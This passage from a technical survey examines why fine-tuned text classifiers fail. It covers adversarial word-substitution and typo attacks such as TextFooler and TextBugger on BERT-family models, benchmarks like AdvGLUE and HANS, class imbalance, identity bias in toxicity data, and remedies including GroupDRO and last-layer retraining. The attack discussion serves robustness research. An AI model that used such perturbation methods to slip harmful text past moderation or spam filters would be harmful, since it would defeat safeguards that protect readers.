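| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | 82.1 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 70 |
| QQP, whether two questions mean the same | 84.7 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 68 |

An example that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may be valid, so failing the transfer test is not evidence that its meaning changed. The 15% limit is closer to a test of meaning but still crude, because it forbids changing even one word in a six-word sentence.

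The workers still rejected between 53% and 71% of the examples they saw, mostly because too few of them agreed on a label. They agreed on a label different from the original for only about 18% to 31% of the examples. Some disagreement would have occurred without the attacks, since the average qualified worker was right 80% of the time on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. If workers' errors were independent, about a quarter of unaltered pairs would also fail the four-out-of-five rule.

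The workers' rejection rate also can't be applied to the examples they never saw. An altered text whose correct answer has changed is likely to be counted as fooling all three models, so the transfer test may have raised the share of invalid examples. The limit on changed words probably lowered it. For TextFooler on SST-2, the success rate was 95% before filtering and 9% after. If the unseen examples were valid as often as the seen ones, the rate of valid success would be roughly 35%, but this is a crude estimate.

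### What AdvGLUE scores can and cannot show

The final test set has 4,978 examples, and standard models did badly on it. The scores are averages over the five tasks.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.76 | 33.68 |
| ELECTRA-large | 93.16 | 41.69 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| T5-large | 90.39 | 56.82 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 91.87 | 59.22 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.67 | 60.86 |

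ELECTRA, an encoder with a different pretraining method, had the best GLUE score and the second-worst AdvGLUE score. People did much better on the examples that passed the filters. A randomly chosen worker matched the majority label 85% to 92% of the time, depending on the task, although requiring four out of five workers to agree almost guarantees a high figure. The examples are good evidence that many valid attacks exist and that different models share some weaknesses.

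Accuracy on the adversarial examples from Wang and colleagues does not measure how often a model would fail in use, because they selected examples that made models fail. Suppose an attack rewords 1,000 inputs and a new model gets 100 of them wrong. A researcher keeps only the 50 rewordings that fooled three similar models, and the new model gets 30 of those wrong because it shares their weaknesses. Its accuracy on the kept set is 40%, although it handled 90% of all the rewordings correctly. The gap between these figures depends on how strict the selection was and how closely the new model resembles the three used for selection.

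The scores reflect this selection. ELECTRA scored 23% on RTE, a two-label task on which guessing would score about 50%. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large are at a disadvantage because they differ from models used in the selection mainly in their random fine-tuning seed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a model could score well just by making different errors from the three models used in the selection, but they reply that ELECTRA, which was not one of the three, still scored below RoBERTa. That supports their claim that the models share weaknesses, but it does not make the score a failure rate.

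The test set is also hard for reasons other than rewording. About 35% of it consists of distracting additions and human-written items that skipped the filtering. Some of the human-written items come from ANLI, a collection of entailment pairs that people wrote to defeat models. BERT-large scored 13% on the ANLI items, but they are hard questions rather than small changes to easy ones.

### Validity in recent attacks

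Newer attacks may still change a text's correct label. In *LBA*, GPT-4o correctly labelled 91.5% of the original film reviews but only 61% to 66% of the versions produced by five attacks that use only the classifier's predicted label. On news topics, it correctly labelled 89.4% of the originals and roughly 76% to 82% of the texts from three of the attacks. Some of these errors may be GPT-4o's own, since a language model can share weaknesses with the classifier under attack. But a drop of at least 25 points on film reviews suggests that the attacks often changed the sentiment or made it unclear.

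*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a worse result. The team's altered texts had good automatic scores, but human evaluators judged that only 7% kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. This is probably worse than typical, because the team had the lowest human ratings in that round of evaluation and 96% of the texts targeted a RoBERTa already trained to resist attacks, which may have required more drastic edits. The team attributes the result to deleting words and to using a language model to propose replacements, some of which were antonyms.

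Other recent work suggests that valid alterations are possible. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 participants compared deceptive statements with summaries of the events they described, and found the altered statements as realistic as the originals. This test is looser than asking whether two texts mean the same, but it involved far more people than most checks of new attacks. *Q-FAKER* (2025), for example, used four human evaluators and ChatGPT, who found that the attack preserved meaning well.

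### Attackers who need not write naturally

The objection also assumes that a fair attack must read well, which real attackers may not care about. A spammer can tolerate ugly text as long as the recipient can still read the offer and follow the link. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that researchers have confused several uses of adversarial examples. They say that studying how a model understands language requires altered texts that are natural and keep their meaning, while security research should start from what attackers want. They therefore assembled a collection of security datasets, Advbench, and proposed a simple attack based on hand-written rules.

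Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that malicious text usually has to work on human readers as well as get past the filter. Readers may distrust a phishing email with strange vocabulary, and a false news story that no one believes does little harm. But insults and advertisements for illegal goods only need to be understood, not believed.

If an adversarial example only has to be understandable to count as valid, crude attacks are often more valid than refined ones. When workers filtered examples for AdvGLUE, they rejected 57% to 78% of those from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, depending on the task. They rejected only 22% to 54% of those from TextBugger, which mostly adds typos. People can usually recover a misspelled word, but they can't as easily recover the original word from a bad synonym.

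## The case that skewed training data hides failures on rare cases

A classifier can fail badly on rare cases without anyone trying to fool it, and its overall accuracy may barely reflect this. Such cases can matter a great deal, and *Improving Imbalanced Learning by Pre-finetuning with Data Augmentation* (Shi, ValizadehAslani and colleagues, 2022) gives the diagnosis of rare diseases as an example. The dispute over whether an altered text keeps its meaning also doesn't arise for these failures, because the test items are mostly ordinary texts.

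### How class frequencies enter the prediction

In *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) distinguish two problems: models tend to over-predict frequent classes, and they generalise poorly from the few examples of a rare class. The over-prediction would occur even with unlimited data.

It comes from the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the training data. An ideal model therefore outputs P_train(y | x), the probability of label y for text x in the training data. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) breaks this down with Bayes' theorem:

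P_train(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) × P_train(y).

Here P(x | y) is the probability of the text among texts with label y, and P_train(y) is the label's frequency in training. With two labels, the log odds are

ln [P(x | positive) / P(x | negative)] + ln [P_train(positive) / P_train(negative)].

If 1% of the training texts are positive, the second term is ln(1/99), or about −4.6. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the model labels a text positive only if the sum is above zero, so the text must be more than 99 times as likely among positive texts as among negative ones.

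Suppose a phrase occurs in 40% of threats and 1% of harmless messages, and the model has no other evidence. After training on equal numbers of both, an ideal model would give a message with this phrase a 98% probability of being a threat. If only 1% of the training messages were threats, it would give the same message a 29% probability and classify it as harmless.

The 29% is correct if threats are as rare in use as in training. Among 10,000 messages, the phrase would appear in 40 threats and 99 harmless messages, so calling them all harmless produces the fewest errors but misses all 40 threats. Most operators would consider a missed threat worse than a false alarm, but neither the loss nor the threshold reflects this. The 29% is too low if threats are more common in use than in training. If they made up 10% of messages, the correct figure would be 82%.

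Because the class frequency is a separate term, an engineer can in principle remove it. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) gives the corrected score for a label y as z − log P_train(y), where z is the model's original score. The correction is exact only if the original probabilities match the training distribution, which is hard to ensure for a class with few examples.

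Frequent classes also dominate training. For each example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a label's score is p − y, where p is the model's probability for that label and y is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1% of the training texts are positive, and the model starts by giving every text a 50% probability of being positive. In every 100 examples, the 99 negative ones each push the "positive" score down by 0.5, and the one positive example pushes it up by 0.5. While the model can't yet tell the texts apart, these pushes balance only when it gives every text a 1% probability of being positive, since 99 × 0.01 = 1 × 0.99. By then the average loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.06, although the model has learned nothing about what positive texts look like. Little loss remains to be reduced, and the positive examples needed to reduce it appear rarely. With random batches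 of 32, about 72% contain none.

### Learning from a handful of examples

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how many examples of a class BERT needs to recognise it. They used named entity recognition, in which a model identifies the names in a text and labels each by type, such as person or place. From CoNLL03, a standard dataset for this task, they removed all but a small number of the sentences that contained a place name. They then fine-tuned BERT on the remaining data and measured its F1 score on place names. They did the same with CoNLL03's "miscellaneous" label, and with DNA and protein names in a biomedical dataset called JNLPBA.

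On CoNLL03, BERT needed about 25 examples of a class before it predicted that class at all. Its score then rose quickly and levelled off at around 100 examples. On JNLPBA, it needed almost 50 examples to start predicting a class, and its score levelled off later.

BERT fitted the few examples it was given about as well as it fitted larger sets, but what it learned did not carry over to new sentences. Tänzer and colleagues see this weakness as the downside of BERT's resistance to mislabelled data. When they scrambled 30% of the labels in CoNLL03, BERT's validation score fell by only 0.9%, provided they stopped training before it began to memorise the wrong labels. BERT first learns patterns that many examples share, which protects it from wrong labels but doesn't help with a class that has only a few examples.

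The figures of 25 and 50 are not general minimums. Place names vary a lot, and a class that people always express in the same few phrases might need fewer examples. The training method also matters. Tänzer and colleagues built a variant of BERT that compares each word with the average representation of each class and picks the nearest. With 15 sentences containing place names, it scored 40 F1 points higher than standard BERT. They also controlled how often rare classes appeared while training this variant, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the new output layer. Still, the 15 sentences contained information that standard fine-tuning failed to use.

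The model may also confuse rare classes with each other. Shi and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis predicting that, when training data is imbalanced, the minority classes collapse to a single vector in the network's top layer, which would leave the model unable to tell them apart.

Rare cases can also occur within a common class. WNUT17 is a dataset of unusual names, and those in its test set do not appear in its training set. BERT found 37% of them, compared with 90% of the names in the full CoNLL03. WNUT17 may also be harder for other reasons.

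### Shortcuts that work on most examples

Group imbalance hides failures in a similar way. Entailment pairs with a negation word make up 0.7% of the MultiNLI training data that Sagawa and colleagues used. A model that got all of them wrong would lose only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, so training does little to stop it from treating negation as a sign of contradiction.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models fine-tuned on MultiNLI use shortcuts based on word overlap, answering "entailment" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. To test this, they generated HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. The table shows its percentage accuracy on HANS, where guessing would give 50%, and the number of MultiNLI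 training pairs that support or contradict each shortcut.

| The first sentence entails any... | Example where this is wrong | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | BERT where the shortcut is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 | 95 | 16 |
| unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 | 99 | 4 |
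| complete clause or phrase within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 | 98 | 16 |

BERT got every pair wrong when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Three older models without BERT's pretraining did worse than BERT on most of the pairs that contradict the shortcuts.

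People found some of these sentences hard too. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate whether or not the correct answer was entailment, so the shortcuts do not explain their errors.

The training data contains little to discourage the shortcuts. Only 261 of its 392,702 pairs contradict the broadest shortcut. In 133 of those, the first sentence has a negation that the second lacks, so a model could get them right by learning another shortcut, that a negation in only the first sentence means contradiction.

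McCoy and colleagues blame the data more than the model. When they added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the training set, BERT scored 100% on HANS and did no worse on MultiNLI. But BERT had not fully learned the general rule. When they left some templates out of the added data, it scored 97% on one omitted template, in which a phrase such as "behind the manager" separates the subject from the verb, but 0% on passive sentences.

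Half of the pairs in HANS are written so that the shortcuts give the wrong answer, so HANS scores do not estimate how often a model fails in use. Among the MultiNLI training pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first, the broadest shortcut gives the right answer 89% of the time. A model can therefore rely on this shortcut and still do well on an ordinary test.

### Toxic comments and the identities they mention

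The CivilComments data, a set of real comments on online articles, provides a more natural test. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, uses about 450,000 of these comments, each with toxicity ratings from at least ten crowd workers. It defines 16 overlapping groups based on which of eight identities a comment mentions and whether the comment is toxic. DistilBERT models with standard fine-tuning averaged 92.2% accuracy on all test comments and 56.0% in the worst group. On toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam, accuracy was 57.4%. Only 520 of the 133,782 test comments belong to that group, so the roughly 220 errors on them lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

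Some of this is ordinary class imbalance, since toxic comments are a minority and the models were less accurate on them in general. The effect of the identities is easier to see in models trained to weight the two labels equally, and *WILDS* breaks down accuracy by identity only for these models. The table compares these models' accuracy with how often comments that mention each identity are toxic. The toxicity shares are for the test data, but the training data has similar proportions.

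| Identity mentioned | Share of comments that are toxic (%) | Accuracy on harmless comments (%) | Accuracy on toxic comments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 9.4 | 92.6 | 69.2 |
| Female | 13.8 | 90.0 | 73.7 |
| Other religions | 14.9 | 87.4 | 72.0 |
| Male | 15.4 | 88.4 | 75.1 |
| Muslim | 23.3 | 80.7 | 72.1 |
| LGBTQ | 27.5 | 76.0 | 73.7 |
| White | 28.2 | 73.4 | 78.8 |
| Black | 31.5 | 72.2 | 79.6 |

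The more often comments about an identity are toxic, the more often the models flag harmless ones. They flagged 28% of the harmless comments that mention Black people and 7% of those that mention Christians. The models seem to use the share of toxic comments about an identity as a prior, which shifts their predictions towards "toxic" regardless of the rest of the comment. But harmless comments about race may also be harder to judge, and *WILDS* notes that raters may disagree more about some identities than others. The usual way to test for this is to train a separate model on each group, but the groups are too small.

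*A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) reports a much smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy for newer models behind Perspective API, Google's public toxicity classifier. However, it calculates a single accuracy figure for each of eight identity groups, combining toxic and harmless comments, and reports the lowest. For the "other religions" group, a model that was right on 95% of the harmless comments but only 57% of the toxic ones would score 89%. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the way accuracy was measured.

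### Whether the gap persists in current models

Recent experiments indicate that much larger models still tend to miss rare classes after fine-tuning on skewed data. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination*, Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune models with between 1 billion and 111 billion weights to rate reports of cyber threats as high, medium or low. Of the 1,136 training reports, 68% were low and 10% high. After training on all of them, the models answered "low" for over 90% of the 486 test reports. They therefore gave a higher rating to at most 48 reports, when 154 deserved one. A program that always answers "low" would be right 68.3% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.271.

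The skew seems to have hurt the models more than the shortage of examples did. The training set had 111 reports of high threats, and the models did better when the researchers discarded most of the other reports, leaving 111 at each level. Before fine-tuning, the same models tended to rate minor threats too high, so their bias toward "low" came from the training data.

Scores are especially poor when the skew is extreme. Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, notes that models often have a macro-F1 below 0.20 on GoEmotions, a dataset with 28 emotion labels, after standard fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. In the most skewed of Inoshita's datasets, the largest class is 528 times the size of the smallest. A training set of 5,000 with that ratio would contain at most nine examples of the smallest class. Rarity is probably not the only cause of the low scores, since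 28 emotions are harder to tell apart than positive and negative reviews.

Overall accuracy can also hide changes in how a model treats rare classes. *AutoTail-BSFGM* (Xiang, Yang and Shen, 2026) tested a training method designed to improve the classification of Chinese academic papers in rare categories. When the models classified papers by title, the method raised average recall across categories by 1.2 points on a protected test set, while accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly.

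Other results are more encouraging. *Event Detection with a Context-Aware Encoder and LoRA for Improved Performance* (2026) reports that, on a task with many rare event types, LoRA raised macro-F1 for most of the models tested, including all the Llama and Qwen models. But the best average recall across event types was only 67%. The threat-rating models also used LoRA, so it evidently does not prevent the problem by itself.

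Recent evidence about shortcuts is more limited. *UNMASK* (2026) found that BERT and RoBERTa still did much worse on the rare groups in MultiNLI, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) also uses BERT for its text experiments. These are old models, so it is less certain that a much larger fine-tuned model would take the same shortcuts.

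## Whether rebalancing repairs failures on rare cases

Some researchers think most of the standard remedies for imbalanced data are unnecessary, because moving the decision threshold has the same effect. van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, argue that imbalance is not a problem in itself. This is right for a model whose probabilities are accurate. But a language model fine-tuned on a dozen examples of a class may be unable to recognise that class at all, and moving the threshold cannot correct this.

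### Setting the threshold by costs

Suppose a false alarm costs C_FP, a miss costs C_FN, and the model gives a text a probability p of being positive. Flagging the text has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and ignoring it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper whenever p is above

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If both errors do equal harm, t is 0.5. If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, t is 1/51, or about 0.02, and the operator should accept up to 50 false alarms for each true case.

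In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, the one informative phrase occurs in 40 of the 100 threats and in 99 harmless messages. An ideal model gives messages with the phrase a 29% probability of being threats and the others 0.6%. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags nothing, and the 100 missed threats are as bad as 5,000 false alarms. At 0.02, it flags the 139 messages with the phrase, leaving 60 missed threats and 99 false alarms, which together are as bad as 3,099 false alarms.

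The other 60 threats still get through. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would mean flagging all 10,000 messages. Only a model that recognises more signs of a threat would do better.

### Changing the data or the loss

Other remedies change the training. Random oversampling duplicates minority examples, and random undersampling discards majority examples. Oversampling keeps all the data, but the model may memorise the copies. A class-weighted loss has a similar effect without copying anything:

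−Σ αⱼ yⱼ log pⱼ,

where αⱼ is the weight of class j, often the inverse of its frequency. Focal loss uses the model's confidence instead:

−Σ yⱼ (1 − pⱼ)^β log pⱼ.

Setting β = 2 reduces the loss by 99% for an example whose true label the model gives a probability of 0.9, but by only 19% if that probability is 0.1. Training then concentrates on hard examples, which often come from rare classes but also include any that annotators mislabelled.

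Logit adjustment is the correction for class frequency described earlier, with an added setting τ for its strength. After ordinary training, it subtracts τ log π from each class score, where π is the class's share of the training data. At τ = 1, this raises the score of a class that makes up 1% of the data by 4.6. Balanced Softmax, a related method, adds the log class counts to the scores during training and omits them at prediction time, so the network's own scores don't have to include the class frequencies.

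For an ideal model, most of these methods have the same effect as moving the threshold. Weighting the positive class by w multiplies the predicted odds by w. Balancing the 10,000 messages multiplies the odds of a threat by 99, so a threshold of 0.5 on the balanced model gives the same decisions as 0.01 on the original one. The engineer is in effect treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, just because threats make up 1% of the data.

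An engineer who balances the data and also lowers the threshold corrects for the imbalance twice. The balanced model would assign even messages without the phrase a 38% probability of being threats, so at a threshold of 0.02 it would flag every message.

### Harm to the probabilities

van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested rebalancing on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. They trained logistic regression models, which are much simpler than language models, on three predictors such as the patient's age. With no correction and a threshold of 0.5, the models caught about 30% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. Rebalancing raised the first figure to around 70% and lowered the second to around 76%. Moving the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had much the same effect.

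The models also ranked patients about equally well with or without rebalancing. Their AUROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80.

However, rebalancing made the predicted risks much too high. The log odds needed a correction of 0.05 or 0.06 without rebalancing, and −1.32 to −1.50 with it. This is about what the formula predicts, since balancing 518 malignant and 2,177 benign training cases should raise the log odds by ln(2,177/518), or 1.44. A patient with a true risk of 10% would get a prediction of about 32%, and a doctor who relied on it might refer her for surgery she doesn't need.

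An engineer who knows about this error can easily correct it. In simulations, van den Goorbergh and colleagues almost eliminated the average error by re-estimating one number, the model's intercept. But rebalancing had not improved the ranking, so they saw no reason to rebalance and then correct the error.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, found the same pattern with a wider range of models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. On a survey of diabetes in US adults, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.83 without rebalancing and 0.80 to 0.82 with it. Its Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, rose from 0.098 to between 0.160 and 0.183. Undersampling clearly improved AUROC in only one case, predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where it rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but the Brier score also rose, from 0.016 to 0.118.

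Rebalancing should also harm predicted probabilities for text, because the harm comes from changing the class frequencies, not from the type of input. But it might sometimes improve the ranking of texts. The clinical models received a fixed list of measurements, whereas fine-tuning changes how the network represents a text, so the balance of examples can affect which features it learns. The threat-rating models described earlier did better after researchers discarded most of the common cases, although shifting the threshold might have worked equally well. Henning and colleagues list as an open question how rebalancing methods affect calibration (the accuracy of predicted probabilities) in language tasks.

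### How much the methods help on text

According to Henning and colleagues' survey, resampling and modified losses typically bring small to moderate gains on text. Several studies of text classification found that oversampling beat undersampling. Training in several stages has had effects ranging from harm to very large gains. But researchers mostly test on different datasets and compare a new method only with others of its kind, so the survey can't rank the methods reliably.

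The best method also depends on the labels. If one large catch-all class contains everything irrelevant, a loss that only ranks the meaningful classes can work better than class weights. Class weights may backfire when a text can have several labels, because each label is then a separate yes-or-no decision, and a high weight on a rare label also increases the influence of the many texts that lack it.

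Shi and colleagues worked with drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose staff need to find the paragraphs on how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug. Their dataset had 5,687 paragraphs on these four topics and 5,367 on anything else. They added a stage before ordinary fine-tuning:

1. They drew equal numbers of examples from each class and paraphrased them by machine translation into German or Russian and back.
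2. They trained only BERT's top layer and classification head on the paraphrases, for one pass.
3. They fine-tuned the whole network on the original, skewed data.

F1 on the four topics rose from 0.894 to 0.905, and from 0.899 to 0.907 in a second test with five different splits. The imbalance was mild, since the four topics averaged about 1,400 paragraphs each. The method helped more on newsgroup posts in which Shi and colleagues had cut ten of the 20 topics to about 60 examples each. F1 on those posts rose from 0.643 to 0.678. The extra stage added paraphrases as well as balance, so balance may not explain all of the improvement.

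Shi and colleagues removed 90% of the negative reviews from a training set of IMDB film reviews. Standard fine-tuning still scored 0.845 on the negative class, compared with 0.846 for their method and 0.837 for oversampling. BERT apparently had enough negative reviews left to learn from, so neither method had much to repair.

Xiang and colleagues combined three methods in AutoTail-BSFGM, their system for classifying Chinese academic papers. It applies a weak logit adjustment to the rarer half of the classes during training, adds a small Balanced Softmax term, and trains on slightly perturbed word vectors. The adjustment has a strength of 0.15, which doubles the odds of a class that makes up 1% of the data. At full strength it would multiply them by 100.

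The gains were correspondingly small. When the models sorted abstracts into 67 disciplines, accuracy on a protected test set rose from 69.4% to 69.9% with one encoder and from 69.0% to 69.4% with another. With the first encoder, accuracy on the rarest disciplines rose from 53.4% to 54.5%. On paper titles, the method got four more predictions right out of 189 in the rarest categories, but ten fewer out of 462 in those of medium frequency. Training took 1.6 to 2 times as long. Xiang and colleagues did not test the method's three parts separately, so the perturbed word vectors might account for some of the improvement.

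Weights and thresholds correct a model's bias towards common classes, but the rarest disciplines remained more than 20 points behind the most common ones, so weights don't appear to have solved the problem for text.

### Minority examples written by language models

Another remedy is to create new examples of the rare class. Henning and colleagues report that adding artificial examples tends to bring larger gains than resampling or a new loss function. Some of these methods edit or translate real texts, while others combine the network's internal vectors for real examples without producing text. In two studies, researchers used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write new texts for the rare classes.

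Current models write far better than GPT-2, so those studies are a poor guide to what generated examples can do now. In principle, a strong model could supply phrasings missing from a handful of real examples, which reweighting or copying those examples cannot do. Xiang and colleagues suggest this as a possible addition to their method but did not test it.

Generated examples can also be wrong. Suppose a class has nine real examples and an engineer adds 91 generated ones, a fifth of which don't belong to it. The class then has about 18 wrong examples, twice the number of real ones. The additions also make the class about 11 times as common in training, which inflates its predicted odds just as oversampling would. The engineer should therefore test the model on real texts with realistic class frequencies. Shi and colleagues warn that artificial examples do not always help, and that those too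 similar to the originals can cause overfitting.

### Training for the worst group

Class weights don't address rare groups within a common class, such as MultiNLI pairs that combine entailment with a negation word. Sagawa and colleagues developed a method for this called GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of minimising the average loss, GroupDRO looks for the weights θ that minimise the loss of the worst group:

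min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g. In practice, the program gives each group a weight and repeatedly multiplies it by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a small step size. It then rescales the weights to add up to one. Groups with high losses thus gain influence over the next update.

On MultiNLI, GroupDRO raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. Sagawa and colleagues got this gain only when they stopped training early. After longer training, the model had fitted at least 99% of the training pairs in every group, so there was almost no loss left to reweight, and worst-group accuracy was 66.4%. In a separate search for the best settings, fixed weights based on group size gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training.

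Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) asked in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* whether such a specialised method was necessary. They fine-tuned BERT with several methods and gave each the same number of tuning attempts. One method, Just Train Twice, trains a model briefly, then trains a second one with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

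| Method | Group labels used in training | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | No | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Undersampling by class | No | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Balanced sampling by class | No | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Undersampling by group | Yes | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Balanced sampling by group | Yes | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 78.0 | 69.9 |

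Simple balancing by group did as well as GroupDRO on CivilComments but trailed it by more than eight points on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too blunt for MultiNLI because negation words affect only a small part of the data. Undersampling all six groups to the size of the smallest removes over 95% of the training pairs, leaving 9,126 of 206,175, yet BERT did no worse on its worst group than before.

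GroupDRO is still competitive. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) treats GroupDRO with early stopping as the strongest version of the method to beat on CivilComments.

### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed a repair that takes less compute. They fine-tuned BERT in the standard way, discarded the classification head, froze the rest of the network, and trained a new head on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. If this works, the network had already learned the features it needed, and the old head was giving too much weight to the shortcut.

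Worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI, and average accuracy fell by less than a point. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, but average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. That drop in average accuracy means roughly 6,500 more errors on a test set of about 134,000 comments, which a moderation team might not accept.

*UNMASK* later reported less favourable results. Retraining the last layer on MultiNLI lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9% and left RoBERTa's almost unchanged at about 71%. The gap between 37.9% and the 74.7% reported by Kirichenko and colleagues is too large to be explained by the small test group of 87 pairs. Differences in the held-out data or the tuning may explain it, but either way the method is less dependable than the first results suggested. The best method in *UNMASK*, which regularises the network's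 internal representations, reached 73.9% with BERT and 77.0% with RoBERTa.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data. They conclude that it can help the worst group but that the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) attributes much of the benefit to the held-out data. On CivilComments, with the amount of data and the group balance held constant, the worst-group accuracies of last-layer retraining and standard training had a correlation above 0.9. The main advantage of last-layer retraining may therefore be that a small held-out set is easier to balance than a full training set.

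### When nobody has labelled the groups

All of these methods are harder to use without group labels. Just Train Twice trains without them by assuming that a briefly trained model's errors reveal the rare groups. But its reported gains on MultiNLI have not held up well. Kirichenko and colleagues list a published worst-group accuracy of 72.6% for it, whereas Idrissi and colleagues measured 67.5%, no better than standard fine-tuning. In *UNMASK*, it scored within about a point of standard fine-tuning for both BERT and RoBERTa.

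Even methods that train without group labels usually need them in the validation set, the data used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points depending on the method, averaged over two text and two image datasets. It fell by 19.7 points for Just Train Twice and 14.9 for GroupDRO. Undersampling by group had the smallest drop, 10.4 points, but it requires group labels in training.

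A team with a limited labelling budget should therefore label groups in the validation set first. It could then use the same examples to retrain the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues recommend. Other researchers have tried to avoid group labels entirely, for example by retraining the last layer with more weight on high-loss held-out examples.

Someone also has to suspect the shortcut before they can label groups for it. The six MultiNLI groups account only for negation words, so a model can improve on all six and still rely on word overlap.

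## Whether fine-tuning itself causes the failures

Whether fine-tuning makes language models brittle depends on what the fine-tuned model is compared with. The baseline could be a network with no pretraining, the same model after fewer rounds of fine-tuning, a pretrained model with frozen weights, or a model that only receives a prompt. Fine-tuned models do better than some of these and worse than others, and the results may differ between attacks and rare cases.

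### Compared with networks that lack pretraining

TextFooler did less damage to BERT, which is pretrained and then fine-tuned, than to older networks. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar advantage without an attack, when models are trained on one kind of text and tested on another. When models trained on IMDB's long amateur reviews had to classify short excerpts from critics, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 63.7% for an LSTM, from 91.8% to 87.6% for BERT, and from 94.3% to 91.0% for RoBERTa. The LSTM is an extreme case, since another older network lost only eight points.

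The fine-tuned models' confidence was also a better guide to whether a text was unfamiliar. An operator might send every text on which a sentiment classifier has low confidence to a human. To catch 95% of the unrelated texts, the operator would also have to send 33% of the ordinary reviews with BERT and 92% with the LSTM.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of pretraining, because BERT also has a different architecture from the older networks. The amount of text does not fully explain the difference either, since some of the older networks used word vectors learned from about 840 billion tokens, while BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned all their pretrained models, so their results cannot show whether fine-tuning removed some of the robustness gained from pretraining.

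### One round of fine-tuning or two

Engineers often start from a model that someone has already fine-tuned for a related task. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues tested how this affects robustness, using ten models and three datasets for detecting gender bias, political bias and hate speech. In the one-round condition, they fine-tuned a model on 600 examples of the target task. In the two-round condition, they first fine-tuned it on 12,000 examples from one of the other datasets, then on the same 600.

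Turbal and colleagues attacked each model with TextFooler and with A2T, which uses the model's gradients to choose words. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent after one round and after two, averaged over both attacks and both possible first tasks. The last three models, which include Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi-2, each have more than a billion weights, and the researchers used LoRA to train them.

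| Model | Gender bias | Political bias | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 39.7 → 47.8 | 45.7 → 51.4 | 46.3 → 47.2 |
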